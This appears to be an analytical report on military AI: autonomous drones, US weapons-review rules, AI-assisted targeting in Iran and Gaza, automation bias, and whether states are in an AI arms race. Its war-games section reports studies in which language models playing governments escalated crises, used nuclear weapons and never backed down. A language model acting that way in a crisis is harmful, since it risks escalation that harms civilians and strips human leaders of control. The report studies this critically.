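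These defences work best when very few harmless objects resemble the target. Far out at sea, an object skimming the waves towards a ship at close to the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile. In crowded skies, even fast targets can be hard to tell apart. For example, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Small drones are harder still to identify, because they can fly at the speed of a bird or a light aircraft, and friendly troops may be flying the same models nearby. The long record of ship defences is good evidence that commanders will accept automatic fire, but weaker evidence that such fire will be safe against drones over a city.

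### Each side's answer to the other

An army that adds guidance to its drones to get past jammers can also overwhelm the other side's gunners more easily. One pilot normally controls one attack drone at a time, so flying 30 at once takes 30 pilots. If the drones can fly most of the route and finish the attack by themselves, a small crew can launch all 30.

The defenders then have a stronger reason to automate their guns and to buy interceptor drones that find their own way to a target. The attackers can respond with decoys, cheap drones with little or no explosive that make the defenders waste ammunition. The defenders again have seconds to act, this time to tell real threats from decoys. They will probably want software to help, so the attackers will try to make decoys that fool it.

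In each round, the new measure can look defensive to the side that adopts it. The gunners want to protect a base, and the drone crews want their weapons to work as well as they did before the enemy bought jammers. Both sides can therefore move towards a war between machines without wanting one. But some countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads and shooting at drones with shotguns, don't add autonomy and give the attacker no particular reason to remove a pilot.

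Wars also spread these methods to countries that aren't fighting. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars probably speed up military AI competition, because they show which systems work and let other states learn from them. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge. On Ukraine's side, British companies will use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drones, according to a September 2026 headline shown with UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Data from real attacks is valuable because it includes the smoke, damage and jamming that a test range may lack. Foreign companies also test weapons at the front through the "Test in Ukraine" programme.

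Kempkey and colleagues think competition will probably get faster, but they don't estimate by how much. They also give an example of drone methods spreading without autonomy. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports later suggested that people with links to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but most of the growth came before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues think that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from war zones to such groups so far.

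States can also learn the wrong lesson from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine turned to cheap drones partly because it had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, and much of the fighting is along a front where both sides know roughly where the enemy is. A navy that expects to fight across an ocean faces longer distances and has fewer places to launch a small quadcopter. Hegseth nevertheless presented the new Autonomous Warfare Command as a response to a general change in war, in which cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread "low-cost, high-precision strike".

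### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review many of them. Before formal development begins, a weapon subject to review needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second round of approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

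At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for more input. The officials also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. Before fielding, they must see evidence that the weapon and its training work, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

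The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including drones that only follow a target chosen by the pilot. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they protect bases or crewed vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target equipment, not people. This covers the example of the 30 drones almost exactly. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. The case for automatic fire is weaker there, because a slow decision may lead to the loss of a machine but not of lives.

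When a weapon does need review, officials must review it again if a change in the software, the mission, the intended targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures takes it substantially outside what they approved. In Ukraine, crews and engineers change drones constantly because the enemy changes its jammers. An army that followed the American rule strictly might need new approvals during a campaign, unless the first approval was broad enough to cover the changes.

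In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and so avoid the delay. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but the waiver removes the extra check by senior officials when pressure to use an unproven weapon is likely to be greatest.

It is hard to tell how often the review has stopped a weapon. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The process began in 2012, so it went seven years without a required review and had little direct effect in that time.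 It may still have discouraged companies and military offices from proposing weapons that would trigger it.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year afterwards. The order calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It doesn't specify whether the approval process should become looser or stricter, though the memorandum as a whole favours faster adoption. The public record doesn't clearly show whether the department issued the update on time or what it changed, so the 2023 rules remain the best guide to American policy.

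Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), written three days after the order, suggested that the department might relax its thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems but keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The 2023 directive contains no such requirement. A Defense Department official made a similar mistake in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Officials who believe the old rules were stricter than they were may not notice how little an update would have to change.

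Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 better shows where policy is heading, although it covers only defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, officials must finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. They must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. Refusing a request therefore takes more work than before, which will do harm if officials had good reason to hesitate and help if they did not.

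### Most drones still have pilots

A sceptic can reply that this is only a tendency so far. Steckler, who drew partly on interviews with members of the Ukrainian armed forces, found that drones still depend heavily on their pilots. He considers autonomous drones one of the hardest uses of military AI. To build them in huge numbers, the United States would also need substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes don't yet exist. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That can be true even though Phalanx fires by itself, because an automatic gun can work from radar and fixed rules without AI.

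Low-cost autonomous drones can also fail in obvious ways. Their cameras work poorly at night, their small processors can run only simple software, and the enemy can paint, cover or imitate the objects that the software is meant to detect. Commanders who have watched a drone follow the wrong object have good reason to prefer one that a pilot controls through a cable. This supports part of the restraint claim, since people do avoid tools that don't work.

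But even an unreliable drone can be worth launching. Once jamming has cut the link, a piloted drone is probably lost anyway, so guidance that works half the time is a large improvement for the crew. When it fails, the crew usually loses only a cheap drone. A failure that hits a civilian car is far worse, but other people suffer most of that harm. This reasoning is weaker for automatic air defence, where a mistake can kill friendly pilots, so commanders have more reason to keep the system off until an attack begins.

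The low share of autonomous attacks is therefore partly due to the current state of cameras, processors and cables. If recognition software improves and stays cheap, or if defenders learn to cut the cables, crews will have more reason to let drones choose targets. Russia and Ukraine have shown that armed forces will field unreliable autonomy when its failures do them little harm. But those failures are local, and a drone that attacks the wrong truck can't threaten the state that launched it. Its use is therefore poor evidence that the state would deploy a system it believed might escape its control.

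## How targeting software shortens human decisions

Armed forces present human approval of each strike as their main protection against mistakes by decision-support software, but this protection works only if the person approving the strike has enough time to find a mistake and is willing to reject the software's recommendation.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose that a drone films a truck beside a warehouse. In a modern decision-support system, the truck might go through six steps:

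1. The drone's video reaches the system, which puts it on one map with satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted calls.
2. An image-recognition model draws a box around the truck and labels it a missile launcher.
3. The software ranks the launcher against other possible targets, using priorities that commanders have set.
4. It proposes a strike by listing the aircraft and missiles in range and the time each would need.
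5. A military lawyer and other staff check whether the truck is a lawful target and how many civilians an attack would endanger.
6. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

The software's time savings come mostly from the first four steps. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. He has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If software did all the collecting instantly, a job that used to take 100 hours would take three, and analysts would still have as long to analyse the data as before.

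Once information can be collected quickly, legal review and approval take up most of the remaining time. A commander who wants even faster strikes can save little time on the earlier steps, so the people whose job is to find reasons not to strike come under pressure to work faster.

Early mistakes also carry through to the end. Heidy Khlaaf, whose comments appear with AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes these systems as chains of algorithms, each with flaws that feed into the next. If the software mislabels a bread truck as a missile launcher, the ranking and the proposed strike both rely on that error, and the lawyer may see the label before the picture. If three automated steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

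### What is known about Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could watch. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. Palantir's Maven Smart System now lets officers do the first four steps and order the strike using a map and menus. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

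All of the US military's combatant commands, its major headquarters, had licences for Maven by early 2026, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users, based on a figure of 20,000 from May 2025 and the growth rate Palantir claims.

The most striking evidence that Maven saves labour comes from exercises. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI may not account for the whole difference, because an exercise is easier than a war and other technology had improved in the intervening twenty years. The Corps's first experiment with Maven, in 2020, did not go especially well.

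Maven also includes a general-purpose language model, Anthropic's Claude. Officers can ask it questions in ordinary English and have it look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the claim but cites no test that supports it.

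In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of use. By then, according to a Washington Post report cited in Verkkouutiset's *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*, military leaders had come to depend on the system, and the Pentagon planned to keep it until a replacement was ready. Commanders would have the same difficulty withdrawing software that their staff used every day if they discovered a serious flaw in it, although this dispute was not about reliability.

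### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026). The total was more than 11,000 by 28 March, according to CENTCOM's fact sheet for the first 29 days, and more than 13,000 by 6 April, according to its fact sheet of that date. The average therefore fell from about 460 targets a day in the first 13 days to 310 a day in the next 16 and 220 a day in the nine after that, although the targeting software presumably did not become slower.

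The pace was fastest in the first 24 hours, with more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said the scale was double that of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026). The two comparisons may count different things, and neither separates the software's contribution from that of the available aircraft and missiles.

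Cooper also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he didn't name any system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven probably helped a great deal, but the public evidence is largely unnamed sources and inferences from the pace of the strikes.

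The clearest official example of AI saving time is in warnings to pilots. In Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026), Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool delivered threat information to cockpits within two or three seconds and had saved many aircraft. US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan said in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that this used to take 20 or 30 minutes. The faster warnings help the crew without rushing anyone's decision about whether to kill.

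*90 Second War*, published by the Australian Army forum The Cove, says humans had under 48 seconds to review each target, a figure that comes from dividing the first 12 hours of the war by about 900 strikes. That would be right only if one person reviewed every target and started when the war began. With 50 reviewers, the same calculation gives 40 minutes per target.

Planners could also have checked many fixed sites long before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged during the fighting, according to The Free Press Journal's *US hits over 13000 targets, 13 American troops killed in Iran war*. Reviewers probably had the least time to check those targets. But information checked in advance can go out of date, which is reportedly part of the reason a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab.

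### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military disputes testimony about how long people spent on each target in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officials. The officials described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants for possible air strikes.

In *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), one source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. According to the investigation, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, yet early in the war it let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, published in The Conversation, reports that another intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a human review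 every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

Gospel proposes places to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) infers that the system collects reports mentioning the same location and suggests that location to analysts interested in a particular person. In Gaza, that location would probably be the person's family home.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the main allegation, saying in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024) that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who have orders to verify independently that each target is lawful. It also told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database", according to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*. Tara John of CNN noted that the IDF did not dispute the tool's existence.

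These accounts are partly compatible. A database that cross-references intelligence about people can produce a list of suspects, whatever its owner calls it. An army can also order its analysts to verify every target while some of them spend 20 seconds on each. But the accounts conflict over whether the checks were meaningful in practice.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) relied on official statements, press reports, interviews and material that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. Outsiders can be fairly confident that both systems exist and help analysts with targeting. The 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews come from anonymous testimony, and one officer's habits may not have been typical.

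### What a quick review misses

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. One officer could look at each for 20 seconds or for 10 minutes:

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Share of errors caught (assumed) | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong targets that remain | 90 | 10 |

The catch rates are assumptions, and the real ones would depend on what the officer can see. If the assumed rates are roughly right, the slow review takes about 161 extra hours and prevents 80 wrong strikes. That is about two hours for each strike prevented, which is little time to spend to avoid attacking the wrong people.

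The slow review doesn't have to delay the campaign either, since thirty officers could finish it in 5.6 hours. A force that once needed 2,000 people for targeting and now needs 20 could, in principle, move 30 of the people it no longer needs there into review. Opinio Juris makes a similar point about Lavender and Gospel, saying they might be a useful start if the IDF had enough analysts to examine each person and place. Hurrying the review is therefore partly a staffing decision, although lawyers and experienced analysts are hard to find quickly.

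More accurate software can still make more mistakes. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 5% but proposes 10,000 targets instead of 1,000. It then proposes 500 wrong targets instead of 100. If the same 20-second review still catches 10% of them, 450 remain.

### Whether people overrule the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to approve many targets were likely causes of the hurried reviews that officials described. This explanation is an informed guess, but experiments have found automation bias in simpler settings.

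Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had more than 500 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one picture without its mark and had to identify it as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answers before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. They were right about 70% of the time at first, but only about half the time after hearing the robot's advice.

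Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore lead officers to trust AI too much.

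The participants in both studies were civilians. Officers have training and experience that these people lacked, but their superiors may also press them to produce more targets quickly. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias is common, but they can't show how often people in a real targeting cell would catch the software's errors.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows the problem a reviewer may face when software correctly detects a vehicle but doesn't establish who is inside. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

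Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Recorded harm rose, but the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so it is unclear whether the software caused the increase.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody will check the results afterwards. He told Newsweek's Tom O'Connor that civilian harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can make the same error happen faster. This supports Sullivan's doubt that armed forces will notice failures, because officers who rarely investigate whom they have hit may believe the software works well.

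### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's drafters saw some of these dangers. They wrote that future war "may require" completely autonomous systems, but they also told commanders to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, they wrote that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whichever tools they use.

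The drafters expect AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, and to check information by comparing data from several sensors. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could catch mistakes, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. In the example of the 1,000 targets, such a check might raise the catch rate without making the review longer. This is a good argument for better software only if officers have time to deal with what it flags.

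The drafters said that relying on AI alone would require clear ethical guidelines, but they did not provide any. In reply, the Pentagon assured Bloomberg that a human stays in the loop, and a Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of several years of work, including exercises and war games.

"May require" is much weaker than a decision to adopt autonomous systems, but it makes that decision depend on the enemy as well as the technology. As in the arms-race argument, a rival's progress could create the requirement even if American systems were still unreliable.

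### Escalation at machine speed

If both sides in a crisis use fast systems, a misunderstanding could grow before any leader hears about it. For example, two navies might face each other, each with software that recommends a response within two seconds. One ship switches on a radar that can guide missiles. The other side's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends aiming missiles at the ship. The first side's software detects this and recommends firing first. Each navy may think it is defending itself. If it takes ten minutes to brief a president, and officers approve each recommendation as soon as it appears, there is time for 300 moves before the president knows what is happening.

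Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this danger to Luisa Rodriguez as a "flash war". He took the idea from flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but armies at war have no equivalent authority that can halt the fighting. Scharre also recalled Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

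Scharre expects the shift to take decades, and there are reasons to agree. Ships and missiles take time to move, which gives people a chance to intervene. Even navies with automatic defences have rarely used them in automatic mode. He thinks cyberattacks will become automated sooner, because they don't have to wait for fuel or ammunition.

Bad data could mislead leaders even if they had plenty of time to decide. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet computer system meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. KGB officers had incentives to send reports, so they sent worthless ones. An AI system with the same task would be hard to test because there are hardly any surprise attacks to test it on.

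Automated weapons might also prevent a war. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He imagined American ships that automatically fired on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade. If Moscow believed the ships would fire, it might turn its own ships back, since it couldn't hope that an American captain would hesitate. But the American ships might fire by accident, and Moscow might think the Americans were bluffing, because a government can't easily prove to an enemy what its software will do.

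### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models behave when they play governments in a crisis. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

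Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave way, even when it was losing.

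Those games had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably when the scenario changed.

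These results are a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen in a real one. The designer of a game chooses which moves are available, and a long list of nuclear options may encourage players to use them. A model may also respond as if it were writing a thriller. Companies have since released more capable models, which may behave differently. Above all, the models in these games acted as heads of government, whereas the language model in Maven helps officers who make the decisions. A more useful experiment would give human commanders a model's advice under a deadline and measure how often they followed it when it was wrong.

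### Faster strikes and victory

Later events support Steckler's view that faster strikes on Iran did not bring strategic success. In July 2026, Cooper reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Four months later, Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

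Other delays limit what fast targeting can achieve. The US military normally starts planning a day's air missions 72 hours ahead, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten that lead time considerably. They also warn that artillery units that fire faster will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

The war with Iran weakens the arms-race argument for targeting software, since the United States had a very large lead and still did not defeat a much weaker country. But speed may matter more between two strong powers, because each side's missile launchers can fire and move away within minutes. The side that finds the other's launchers first could destroy many of them before they fire, which might decide the opening battle even if it didn't decide the war. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hours of a war may therefore still want the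 fastest system it can get.

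## Whether there is an AI arms race, and why states believe there is

Governments want fast weapons and targeting software partly because they fear that a rival will get them first. Many officials and journalists call this an AI arms race. A government in such a race may have little time to test what it builds, and one that mistakenly believes it is in a race may hurry unnecessarily.

### What an arms race is

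The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a strict definition in 1979. Two or more states are in an arms race if:

- their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time
- they increase it because of each other rather than for domestic reasons
- their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other
- their military capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace treated growth in military spending of 4–5% a year, after inflation, as normal, and put growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20–25%. A budget growing at 4.5% a year takes about 16 years to double, while one growing at 20% takes less than four. Other scholars use different thresholds or count weapons instead of money, but most look for a rapid rise above the normal level. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United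 States and the Soviet Union.

A state that replaces its old tanks at the usual pace is modernising, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. Companies that compete to sell chatbots are commercial rivals, even if armies are among their customers. These companies may also have different goals, since Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. A government with no enemies could still want to lead the world in AI for prestige or economic growth.

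### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied Wallace's definition to military AI. He thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on rivalry and comparable strength, but not the one on spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so the country that uses it best in its civilian economy may gain more power in the long run than the one that puts it into weapons first.

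Scharre still thought that military competition in AI was dangerous and that believing in a race could make it worse. Armed forces that expect a rival to field a system first may cut their own testing short. Militaries are also used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020.

His clearest example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow problem but carried out only 33 because they were behind schedule. The same problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The case is therefore good evidence that armed forces cut corners under time pressure, but it doesn't show how much a foreign rival would add to that pressure.

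Scharre also argues that military bureaucracies can be slow overall and still rush a programme past its tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

### American money and the new command

American spending plans have changed a lot since 2021. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. For 2027 it sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

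The two requests cover different things, so the apparent fourfold increase in a year may be misleading. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the larger request includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack. Only $4.5 billion, or about 8%, is for "collaborative autonomy", which helps drones work together.

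The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests and integrates drones, would rise from $226 million to $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the budget request brings all the department's unmanned efforts together for the first time. Much of the apparent growth could therefore be money that used to appear elsewhere.

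Congress also has to approve the group's money, only $1 billion of which is in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The administration wants $350 billion for defence from that bill. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the House had proposed only $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts.

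The full $1.5 trillion defence request is 42% larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That increase is far above Wallace's threshold. The $1.15 trillion in the ordinary budget alone would be an increase of about 9%, or about 15% with the House's $60 billion added. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Whether American spending grows at the pace of an arms race therefore depends on a vote in Congress. A single large increase would not yet be a spiral, and Hegseth has called the extra money a one-time investment.

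The Autonomous Warfare Command is a more lasting commitment. Senators had already proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Most combatant commands use equipment that the army, navy and other services buy, but this one is meant to have its own powers over buying and deploying autonomous systems.

The Pentagon has approved the mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command and plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is supposed to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

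The command is about as consistent with modernisation as with an arms race. Its planners want to win the "cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. The war in Ukraine would give them good reason to want this even if China had no military AI.

Wallace's definition could also miss a race in cheap drones. The US Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. The $1 billion is about 0.1% of one year's defence budget, so two countries could race to build millions of such drones without raising their total spending much. Hegseth told an army conference in October that he expected "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later. The case for calling this a race is stronger if we count weapons instead of money, at least on the American side.

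### Chinese money, doctrine and purchases

China's official defence budget grew fastest before AI became a military priority. Growth averaged 12.7% a year from 2001 to 2014 and 7% from 2015 to 2025, according to the Lowy Institute. The budget rose by 7% in 2026, before adjusting for inflation, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, sees the 2026 figure as an acceleration because China had cut its economic growth target to 4.5% and falling prices let the military buy more with the same money (FDD 2026). This is a fair argument that the military is taking a larger share of the economy, but 7% is still below Wallace's threshold for a race.

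The official budget also omits some spending, including some military research. For 2025 it came to about $247 billion, while two independent institutes estimated the true total at $336 billion and $341 billion. If the omitted spending has grown faster than the official budget, the true growth rate is above 7%. The published figures don't show how much of the total goes to AI.

Chinese doctrine is easier to study. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping has set the PLA three stages of modernisation. "Mechanization" means acquiring modern weapons, "informatization" means connecting them and collecting their data, and "intelligentization" means using AI to handle that data, automate weapons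 and speed up decisions. The most ambitious goal is to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

The articles focus most on using AI to speed up kill chains. Their writers also worry about scarce data, weak algorithms, commanders who don't understand AI, and enemies who might hack it. But Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond anyone's control. If PLA commanders think the same way, they may not recognise the dangers that would have to restrain them. Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what commanders think, however, and officers may discuss such dangers in private.

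The PLA's procurement requests give practical evidence of why it wants military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others sought ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites, so rivalry with the United States is clearly one motive. But the PLA also has a domestic reason for wanting decision-support software, because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgment.

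Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments, and they couldn't tell whether the PLA adopted the results. The requests are good evidence of broad interest, but not of deployment at scale. They also leave out secret projects, which could be much larger.

Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, says that the United States, China and others are "now actively racing" to develop military AI. He has a point in the everyday sense of "racing", because each country is developing these weapons with the other in mind. But the evidence doesn't show a race by Wallace's definition, because China's known spending isn't growing fast enough and the largest American increase is still only a request.

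### Why AI invites overestimates

Military AI is harder to assess from outside than warships, which an analyst can count in a satellite photograph. Two drones that look identical may carry software of very different quality, and an army can copy a good program to thousands of drones at little cost. Outsiders can count some of the things AI needs, such as chips and data centres, but a data centre that trains a targeting model may look exactly like one that runs a chatbot.

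In China much of the expertise is also spread among private companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that close to three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI to the PLA reported no state ownership. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private firms also won most of the contracts to build military tools with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. To judge what the PLA can do, a foreign agency has to assess hundreds of companies, many of which also have civilian customers.

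Governments choose which military systems they display. China put unmanned vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft at the centre of its parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. China has also displayed armed four-legged "robot wolves" at an exercise. A parade can prove that a robot exists and can move, but not that it will find the right target through smoke while someone is jamming it.

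Most of the evidence that would settle such questions is secret. Officials know about their own side's failed tests but often see only a rival's public displays and promises. They may therefore compare their own system's actual performance with what the rival claims for its system.

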